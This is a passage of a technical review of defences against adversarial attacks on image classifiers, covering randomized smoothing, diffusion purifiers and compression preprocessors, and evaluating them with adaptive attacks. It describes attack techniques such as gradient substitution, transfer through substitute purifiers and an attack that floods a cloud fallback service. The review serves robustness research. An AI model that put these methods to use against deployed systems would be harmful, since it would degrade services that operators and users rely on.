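Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used a network with 305 million weights that other researchers had pretrained on a larger dataset. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method that used no extra data.

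These results don't fit the picture of a shrinking misclassified region. The frozen ImageNet classifier correctly classifies 88.6% of unaltered validation images. After smoothing with the lowest noise level, its accuracy was 82.8% on a sample of 1,000. N therefore contains at least about 6% of natural images, counting abstentions as errors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, so N contains at least about 10%.

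The preprocessor falls far short of the condition that it create no new errors, and the probability of the misclassified region has increased. Robustness has still improved greatly. Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, whereas the smoothed classifier is certified on 71.1% of the images. The defence adds errors but keeps them further from most natural images. Nguyen and Sinha's lemma can't explain this kind of gain, because its conclusion is false here.

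### Why one step, and why many votes

Carlini and colleagues found that running the full multi-step process made classification worse. At σ = 1, a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full process gave sharp pictures with invented details, sometimes of a different class, which is the purification error described above. They attribute the worse results to the fresh noise added at every step, which destroys information about the original.

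A test with a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise supports this. The CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data classified 35.8% of the images correctly after one-step denoising at σ = 1, and 53.8% after the multi-step method. For the larger pretrained network, accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%.

Xiao and colleagues kept the random steps in DensePure, which runs a ten-step reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy of the image and takes the most common label. More steps raised certified accuracy with this vote but lowered it without. This agrees with the calculation on the line, where one random run is often wrong but the majority is right.

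The size of DensePure's advantage is less certain. When Xiao and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues, they got higher certified accuracy than published on ImageNet (74.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.0% at 3.0) and lower on CIFAR-10. Compared with the published CIFAR-10 results, DensePure is level at a radius of 0.25 (76.6% versus 76.7%) and about five points ahead at 1.0 (37.4% versus 32.1%).

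### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, argue that the frozen classifier has become a weakness. A one-step denoiser returns the clean image plus σ times its error in estimating the noise, so C receives images unlike those it trained on. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ. To address this, the researchers search for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their method changes the classifier.

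Carlini and colleagues had already measured the gain from this kind of adaptation. A little extra training on denoised pictures raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4% for the CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data, and from 32.1% to 35.5% for the larger one. An operator who can't retrain C doesn't get these gains.

Other recent work also combines a diffusion denoiser with a classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts the reverse process from pure noise and steers it towards the input over several steps, with a certificate that covers the whole sequence. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) seeks an alternative to using one noise level for all inputs, and builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser and a separate classifier.

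The highest recent percentages are for L1 distance rather than Euclidean distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 84.3% and 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, depending on the type of noise, where earlier methods had reached at most 69.8%. L1 distance is never smaller than Euclidean distance, so an L1 certificate covers fewer changes than a Euclidean one of the same radius. The new method also passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no approximation of f. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable even when they use the same distance.

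### What a certificate covers

An operator can compute a certificate for each image that arrives. If the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, g would have given the original image the same label, because the original lies within that radius. That label may still be wrong, and the operator has no correct label to check it against. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy at radius ε estimates a lower bound on the robustness of g, if truth proximity holds.

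The certificate also covers only Euclidean distance, and the radii in the table are small for large pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of one of the 256 levels, which is too small for a stored image to record. Even a radius of 3.0 allows only about two levels. The certificate covers larger changes when they affect few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel or 8 levels in 1,000 pixels. These guarantees do not cover rotations, crops or most L∞ attacks on photographs, and researchers can test purifiers against these only by running attacks, as the next section describes.

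Certification takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at their reported speed of 825 images per second. For ImageNet they used 10,000 copies at 1.5 seconds each, or about four hours for one image on one processor. DensePure multiplies the denoising work by up to 400, since each noisy copy needs 40 runs of ten steps. Xiao and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation, and report that ten runs of two steps still give useful certificates. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the operator then doesn't know how much the image can change without changing the label.

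## Experiments on preprocessors with old attacks and with attacks that adapt

An attack proves less than a certificate does, but it works for any preprocessor and any distance measure. It can also test the assumption the 2017 proof depends on most, that the defended classifier makes no new errors. Nguyen and colleagues published such a test alongside their proof, and the results contradict the assumption.

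### The learned denoiser on MNIST

Each training example consists of an input x′, the clean image x that the denoiser D should return, and the correct label. In half of the examples x′ is an attacked copy of x, and in the other half it is x itself. Training minimises

‖x − D(x′)‖ − log p(y(x) | D(x′)),

where p(y | z) is the probability that C gives to the label y for the image z. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image, and the second pulls it towards an image that C labels correctly. If C misclassifies a clean image, the second term pushes D to alter that image until C gets it right. The loss therefore rewards repairs to natural errors as well as to attacked images.

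Nguyen and colleagues trained one denoiser on FGSM images and another on Carlini-Wagner images, then tested each on old (oblivious) attacks and new (adaptive) ones. The table gives the accuracy with each denoiser on the type of attack used to train it.

| MNIST test images | C alone, FGSM | C∘D, FGSM | C alone, Carlini-Wagner | C∘D, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.45% | 96.77% | 99.45% | 98.6% |
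| Old attack | 0.72% | 88.5% | 0.03% | 95.42% |
| Fresh attack | – | 13.75% | – | 0.14% |

The first row shows that the lemma's conclusion is false for both denoisers. C classifies 9,945 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the classifier with the FGSM denoiser classifies 9,677 correctly. That denoiser therefore caused errors on at least 268 images that C had classified correctly, and the error rate rose almost sixfold. The Carlini-Wagner denoiser caused errors on at least 85 such images.

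In the second row, at least 87% of the old FGSM images went from a wrong label to the right one. Someone who tested only old attacks would have judged the defence a success.

A fresh attack removed most of the gain. Under a fresh Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 0.14% with the denoiser and 0.03% without it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 95.42% accuracy on old images to the thin layer in which this attack's images lie. A slight change in the boundary puts the old images back on the right side, but a new run of the attack finds the new boundary.

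The size of the FGSM attack is uncertain. The paper reports an average distance of 14.99, but its stated step size allows at most 0.84, and another table lists 4.55 for what should be the same images. If 14.99 is correct, the changes are large enough to erase a digit, so the original label may no longer apply. Without knowing the attack's size, we can't compare these accuracies with those from later work.

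### Five rounds of attack and retraining

A defender can also train on the fresh attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran five of their repeated rounds with FGSM.

| Round | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under fresh FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (C alone) | 99.36% | 0.72% |
| 1 | 97.70% | 13.70% |
| 2 | 97.61% | 24.86% |
| 3 | 97.95% | 43.39% |
| 4 | 97.79% | 52.88% |
| 5 | 97.77% | 56.57% |

The last column is the paper's best evidence for the method. The gain was 18.5 points in the third round but only 3.7 in the fifth. The researchers stopped when a single round took more than 24 hours. On CIFAR-10, training required too much computation within two rounds, so there is no comparable result for colour photographs.

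Under Lemma 3.3, each round's misclassified region lies inside the previous one, so accuracy on a fixed test set cannot fall. In the middle column, it fell in rounds two, four and five, by 9, 16 and 2 images. These losses are small, but each one shows that the new denoiser led to errors on images the previous one had handled correctly. The good-memory condition therefore failed in practice, even in its corrected form.

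FGSM is also a weak test because it takes a single step along the gradient, and a network can learn to make that step misleading while misclassified inputs remain close by. The paper gives no result for an iterated attack with a large budget against the fifth classifier. Retraining against the Carlini-Wagner attack brought only a very small improvement over the rounds.

### Noise on the classifier's scores

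Nguyen and colleagues' second defence, meant for small-change attacks, adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each of the classifier's output scores. This hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. Under a fresh Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 93.60% on MNIST and 77.70% on CIFAR-10, where C alone had scored about zero. Under FGSM, accuracy was only 0.74% on MNIST and 4.19% on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who can choose between the two attacks can use FGSM and still fool the classifier on more than 95% of images.

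The researchers also attacked their own defence by averaging the scores over many queries before each use. Accuracy on MNIST was 95.14% with 500 queries and 82.07% with 5,000, and they concluded that averaging helps the attacker only a little.

That test leaves out a simpler adaptation. If an attack stops where the two highest scores are equal, the noise will favour the correct label about half of the time. The attacker can instead continue until the wrong label leads by a margin. If the lead is 5, noise of this size reverses it only about once in 5,000 tries. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that does this, but the paper reports no test that used it, so the 93.60% measures resistance to one configuration of the attack.

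Nguyen and colleagues then combined the two defences. After five rounds, the combination scored 97.73% on unaltered images, 56.45% under fresh FGSM and 79.3% under fresh Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner score had been 94.2% before the first round, so the denoisers weakened the protection that the noise gave.

### What a single attacked image can prove

When an attack on C∘D produces an image that C∘D misclassifies, running C alone on that image shows whether D introduced the error. If C is right, the image belongs to the newly broken set N, and this one image refutes the claim that the misclassified region has shrunk. If C is also wrong, D failed to repair an existing error, which is compatible with shrinkage. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how C did on the fresh images, so the 13.75% doesn't show how many of these errors were new.

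Attacks cannot establish the opposite, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness and an untried attack may still find a member of N.

Accuracy under attack can also mislead in a comparison of two classifiers. If C is right on 43% of images under attack and C∘D on 8%, the preprocessor has probably done harm, but the attack on C may have missed errors that the attack on C∘D found. Running C once on each image that fooled C∘D would settle the question. None of the studies below reports this check.

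### The 2018 finding on obfuscated gradients

Many defences of the 2010s scored well because the attacks against them had no useful gradient. Rounding pixel values is the simplest example. A rounded value stays constant under small changes to the input and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based attack makes no progress. This is a form of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients.

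*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave a general way to attack preprocessing defences. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), the attacker runs the real preprocessor D to compute the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation is the identity function, which works when D(x) is close to x. Alternatively, the attacker can train a second network to imitate D. For random defences, the attacker also averages the gradient over several draws, although Gao and colleagues later found that this is often unnecessary.

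JPEG compression had already failed in a similar way. According to Räber and colleagues, one group argued in 2017 that JPEG was a very effective defence, and Shin and Song bypassed it entirely that year by writing a differentiable version of the compression step.

After 2018, researchers no longer accepted tests with old attacks as serious evidence, and they expected anyone who proposed a defence to attack it themselves. Räber and colleagues think proposers often fail to make an honest effort to do this. Several of the results below come from researchers who repeated an earlier evaluation more carefully.

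### When a preprocessor weakens a robust classifier

A poor preprocessor does little harm if C has no resistance to attack, because accuracy under attack is already about zero. It can do more harm if C is robust. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* placed several denoisers trained on old attacks in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the whole combination with a budget of 8/255. The first two columns are for a classifier trained with PGD, and the third is for one trained with TRADES, a related method.

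| Preprocessor | Unaltered images | Under adaptive PGD | TRADES classifier under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% | 44.10% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% | 16.35% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% | 17.36% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% | 18.51% |
| JATP (the paper's own) | 83.65% | 41.65% | 43.25% |

All three older denoisers slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Under attack, adding HGD cut the first classifier's accuracy by more than four fifths. Because the gap is so large and appears under several different attacks, N almost certainly contains errors close to at least a third of the test images.

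One of the two causes the paper gives is that the denoisers trained on images computed once, against a classifier whose weights never change, so the training set contained no attacks on the denoisers themselves. When the researchers retrained two denoisers on fresh attacks, both did much better, but still worse than using no denoiser.

The second cause is that the denoiser itself is easy to disturb. In an example with an adaptive attack, the average L1 distance between the attacked images and the clean ones was 7.51 before denoising and 18.68 after, about 2.5 times as large. As the section on the proof explained, a preprocessor that can increase distances, as this one did, gives no guarantee even when it returns every clean image to a safe place.

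JATP addresses both causes. At every training step it recomputes the attack against the current C∘D, with C frozen, and penalises D when clean and attacked images produce different internal features in C. This recovered nearly all the lost robustness but added none, since 41.65% and 43.25% are still below the figures for no preprocessor. A variant was trained together with a classifier whose weights could also change, then placed in front of the first classifier. It scored 43.89% under PGD and 42.99% under a version of PGD with another loss, compared with 43.29% and 43.27% for the classifier alone, so it made no real difference.

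Räber and colleagues found the same with a different kind of preprocessor, a learned compression model. When they put it in front of eleven of the best classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, every classifier's accuracy under attack fell. A preprocessor seems to help little when adversarial training has already made the classifier robust. The case for preprocessing is stronger when C has no robustness and the operator can't retrain it.

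### Diffusion purifiers under full gradients

DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' purifier, is the best-studied preprocessor of that kind. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked it with full gradients by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes longer. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged the gradient at each step over 20 random runs of the purifier. With 100 denoising steps per run, that comes to about 400,000 passes through the diffusion network for one image.

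The table shows the accuracy that successive groups of researchers measured for essentially the same defence on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 90% and 91% throughout.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Identity function in place of the purifier's gradient | 81.40% |
| Original evaluation (2022) | 71.29% |
| Re-evaluation by Chen and colleagues (2023) | 53.52% |
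| Re-evaluation by Lee and Kim (2023) | 51.13% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 20 runs | 45.83% |
| Full gradients, 200 steps, 40 runs | 45.64% |
| Full gradients, 400 steps, 20 runs | 46.16% |

The purifier's measured accuracy fell by 25 points from the original evaluation, although the purifier itself did not change. The last three rows agree within the margin of error, about 1.3 points on their sample of 512 images. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that more computation of the same kind won't help the attacker. This is reasonable evidence that PGD can't lower the accuracy further, though a different method might.

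An undefended network scored 0% under the same kind of attack, so even 45.83% is a large improvement. Because the attacker had full knowledge and a large computing budget, this figure deserves more weight than the 88.5% from 2017.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the purifier. Their model, ADBM, learns to recover clean images from noisy attacked images as well as from noisy clean ones. During fine-tuning, PGD creates the attacked images by searching for the perturbation that most misleads the frozen classifier after denoising. The fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training a diffusion model from scratch.

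They compared the preprocessor on CIFAR-10 with DiffPure and with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture as the frozen classifier. Both the preprocessor and DiffPure used a faster sampler with five denoising steps. The attack budgets were 8/255 for L∞, 12 for L1 and 1 for L2.

| Defence | Unaltered | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
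| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training protects far better than the purifiers against the attack family it trained on, but far worse against the other two. The purifiers lose some protection against L∞ but still protect against all three families. This breadth matters to an operator who can't predict the attack, and it fits the earlier evidence on attack families. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained network and their own averaged PGD on the purifiers. They report that averaged PGD was the strongest attack they tried on purifiers.

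Both purifiers made the classifier misclassify some natural images it had classified correctly without them. ADBM lowered accuracy on natural images from 97.02% to 91.9%, so N contains at least 5% of them. As with the certified defences in the previous section, robustness improved even though the misclassified region grew.

Li and colleagues also prove that if ADBM's training loss were zero, one denoising step would return every attacked image exactly to its clean original. But a zero loss already means that the network recovers the clean image from every noisy attacked one, so the premise contains the conclusion, much as in the 2017 lemma. The theorem also covers only the perturbations that appear in training, whereas an attacker computes new ones against the finished model.

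Some methods published as improvements to DiffPure did worse than the original under the stronger test. One that steers the output towards the input image scored 22.07% under L∞, and one that pushes the image towards a higher likelihood scored 13.28%.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, three attacks that only query the model reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to between 9% and 17%. With either purifier, accuracy stayed above 92%, close to its level on unaltered images. An attacker without access to the purifier and the classifier would find these systems hard to break with such attacks. Li and colleagues consider an attacker without this access more realistic.

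### Compression that produces realistic images

Räber and colleagues tested image compression on the ImageNet validation set, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the frozen classifier. Apart from JPEG, their preprocessors are neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. Some are trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are also trained for realism, meaning that reconstructions should be statistically indistinguishable from natural images, so they fill in plausible texture where compression discarded the real texture.

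| Preprocessor | Unaltered | Attack ignores D | Attack uses D's gradient | Attack uses an imitation of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

JPEG compression scores 65.68% against an attack that doesn't account for it, and results like this made compression look promising in 2016. The score drops to 5.19% when the attack takes the compression into account.

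Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack that used its gradients achieved nothing, and one that ignored the preprocessor did better. Räber and colleagues checked this by replacing the gradient with random numbers. Accuracy under attack was practically the same, so the real gradient had carried no usable information. An attack using an imitation network then broke the defence almost completely. The attack that uses D's own gradient is usually the strongest, but running it alone would have given an accuracy under attack of 78.84%.

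High-realism CRDR did best, but its figure in the table comes from an attack with only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, its accuracy fell from 36.10% at ten steps to 23.30% at 50 and 19.22% at 400. With a budget of 8/255 and 400 steps, its accuracy was 6.46%. The gains that Stalder and colleagues found with ten-step attacks might also shrink with more steps.

The researchers conclude that realism makes a preprocessor harder to attack. The comparison between the two CRDR settings supports this, though part of the gap arises because the realistic version is also more accurate on unaltered images. Of the images each version classified correctly without an attack, the realistic one still classified 31% correctly after 400 steps, and the other 17%. The preimage form suggests a reason, since C's errors on unnatural pictures do no harm if D never produces such pictures. Räber and colleagues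 present the finding as an obstacle that future attacks may overcome.

They also compare compression with diffusion. One diffusion purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images on their hardware, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. The paper judges the two comparably robust, based on ten-step attacks. That comparison is unreliable, given how far CRDR's robustness fell when the attack ran longer.

### What purifiers do to a perturbation

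One might picture a purifier as undoing the attack and handing back the original image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examined this with response maps. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 16/255, purified the result, and compared it with the purified version of the clean image. They did this with five noise patterns, and averaged random purifiers over ten runs each time. Every pixel value then received one of three labels:

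- Purified: the output never moved by more than 2/255.
- Smooth: the output always moved by more than that, and in the same direction whichever way the input had moved.
- Sensitive: anything else.

Many positions came out as smooth and fewer as purified. Wang and colleagues infer that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly push it in a consistent direction.

The inference goes a little beyond the maps, because they record the response to random noise and an attack is not random. A random purifier can also be labelled "smooth" by chance. If its output ignored the noise but varied a good deal between runs, the single baseline would be higher or lower than all five comparison values about a third of the time, and the position would then usually count as smooth. The repair condition in the 2017 proof requires only that C label the output correctly, not that the purifier recover the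 clean image.

The paper's more direct evidence comes from attacks. Wang and colleagues took 500 ImageNet-style pictures that a ResNet-50 labels correctly and put eight purifiers in front of it, one at a time. They computed each attack through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model with three denoising steps, without using the other eight. The attack budget was 4/255. The table shows how often the final label was wrong.

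| Purifier | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the ninth purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
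| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The first column gives a counterexample to shrinkage for every purifier in the list. C classified all 500 pictures correctly without a purifier, but each purifier made it misclassify some of them even with no attack. The diffusion models caused few of these errors, and the filters caused considerably more.

Four of the diffusion purifiers look almost perfect in the second column. An attack designed without regard to DiffPure raises its error rate by only 1.2 points. An attack designed against a similar defence, without access to DiffPure, raises the rate to more than ten times that on unattacked pictures. The defended classifiers therefore share many errors near the same pictures, although the purifiers work in quite different ways.

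An operator therefore gets limited protection from keeping the purifier secret or switching at random between several purifiers. The choice of substitute still matters, because the attack succeeded against DiffPure on only 7.4% of the pictures when Wang and colleagues computed it through the mean filter instead. The attacker also knew the classifier exactly in all of these tests. An attacker who had to guess both the classifier and the purifier would presumably do worse, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

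### Attacks that aim at confidence

So far, an attack has counted as successful when the final label is wrong, but some systems can be harmed while the label stays right. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a small on-device classifier that answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud. The classifier counts as confident only if the gap between its two highest probabilities is above 0.72. An attacker who narrows the gap can flood the cloud service without sending any extra requests.

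The device sent 46.3% of 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures to the cloud before the attack and 99.9% after an attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud, and who tried at most 30 random changes to each picture, raised the share to 88.5%. On a separate set of 2,000 pictures, adding the same precomputed perturbation to every picture raised the share from 45.85% to 78.75%.

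Gu and colleagues tested twelve preprocessing settings that need no training, first with attacks not designed for them and then with attacks that substituted gradients and averaged over random draws. They report that the adaptive attacks defeated these defences. The lowest attack success rate they cite in this experiment is 998 out of 1,000 pictures (95% confidence interval 99.28% to 99.98%).

A preprocessor in this system should be judged on all the inputs for which the small model's confidence is too low, including many that it labels correctly, rather than on the misclassified region M_C. A preprocessor could shrink M_C without shrinking this larger set, or could even enlarge the set by blurring pictures and so lowering the model's confidence. The definitions and the lemma still apply if "low confidence" replaces "wrong label", but the lemma's no-new-errors condition has the same weakness.

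The two kinds of harm also overlap. The attack was not set up to change labels, but the small model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 28.8%. The larger model, which the attack did not target, classified 905 of 999 clean pictures correctly, but only 823 of the altered versions. Gu and colleagues placed their own defence outside the classifier. It limits how many pictures each user can send to the cloud and does not try to detect or remove the perturbation. This protects identified users from delays, but it can turn away legitimate anonymous users, who then receive the small model's less accurate answer.
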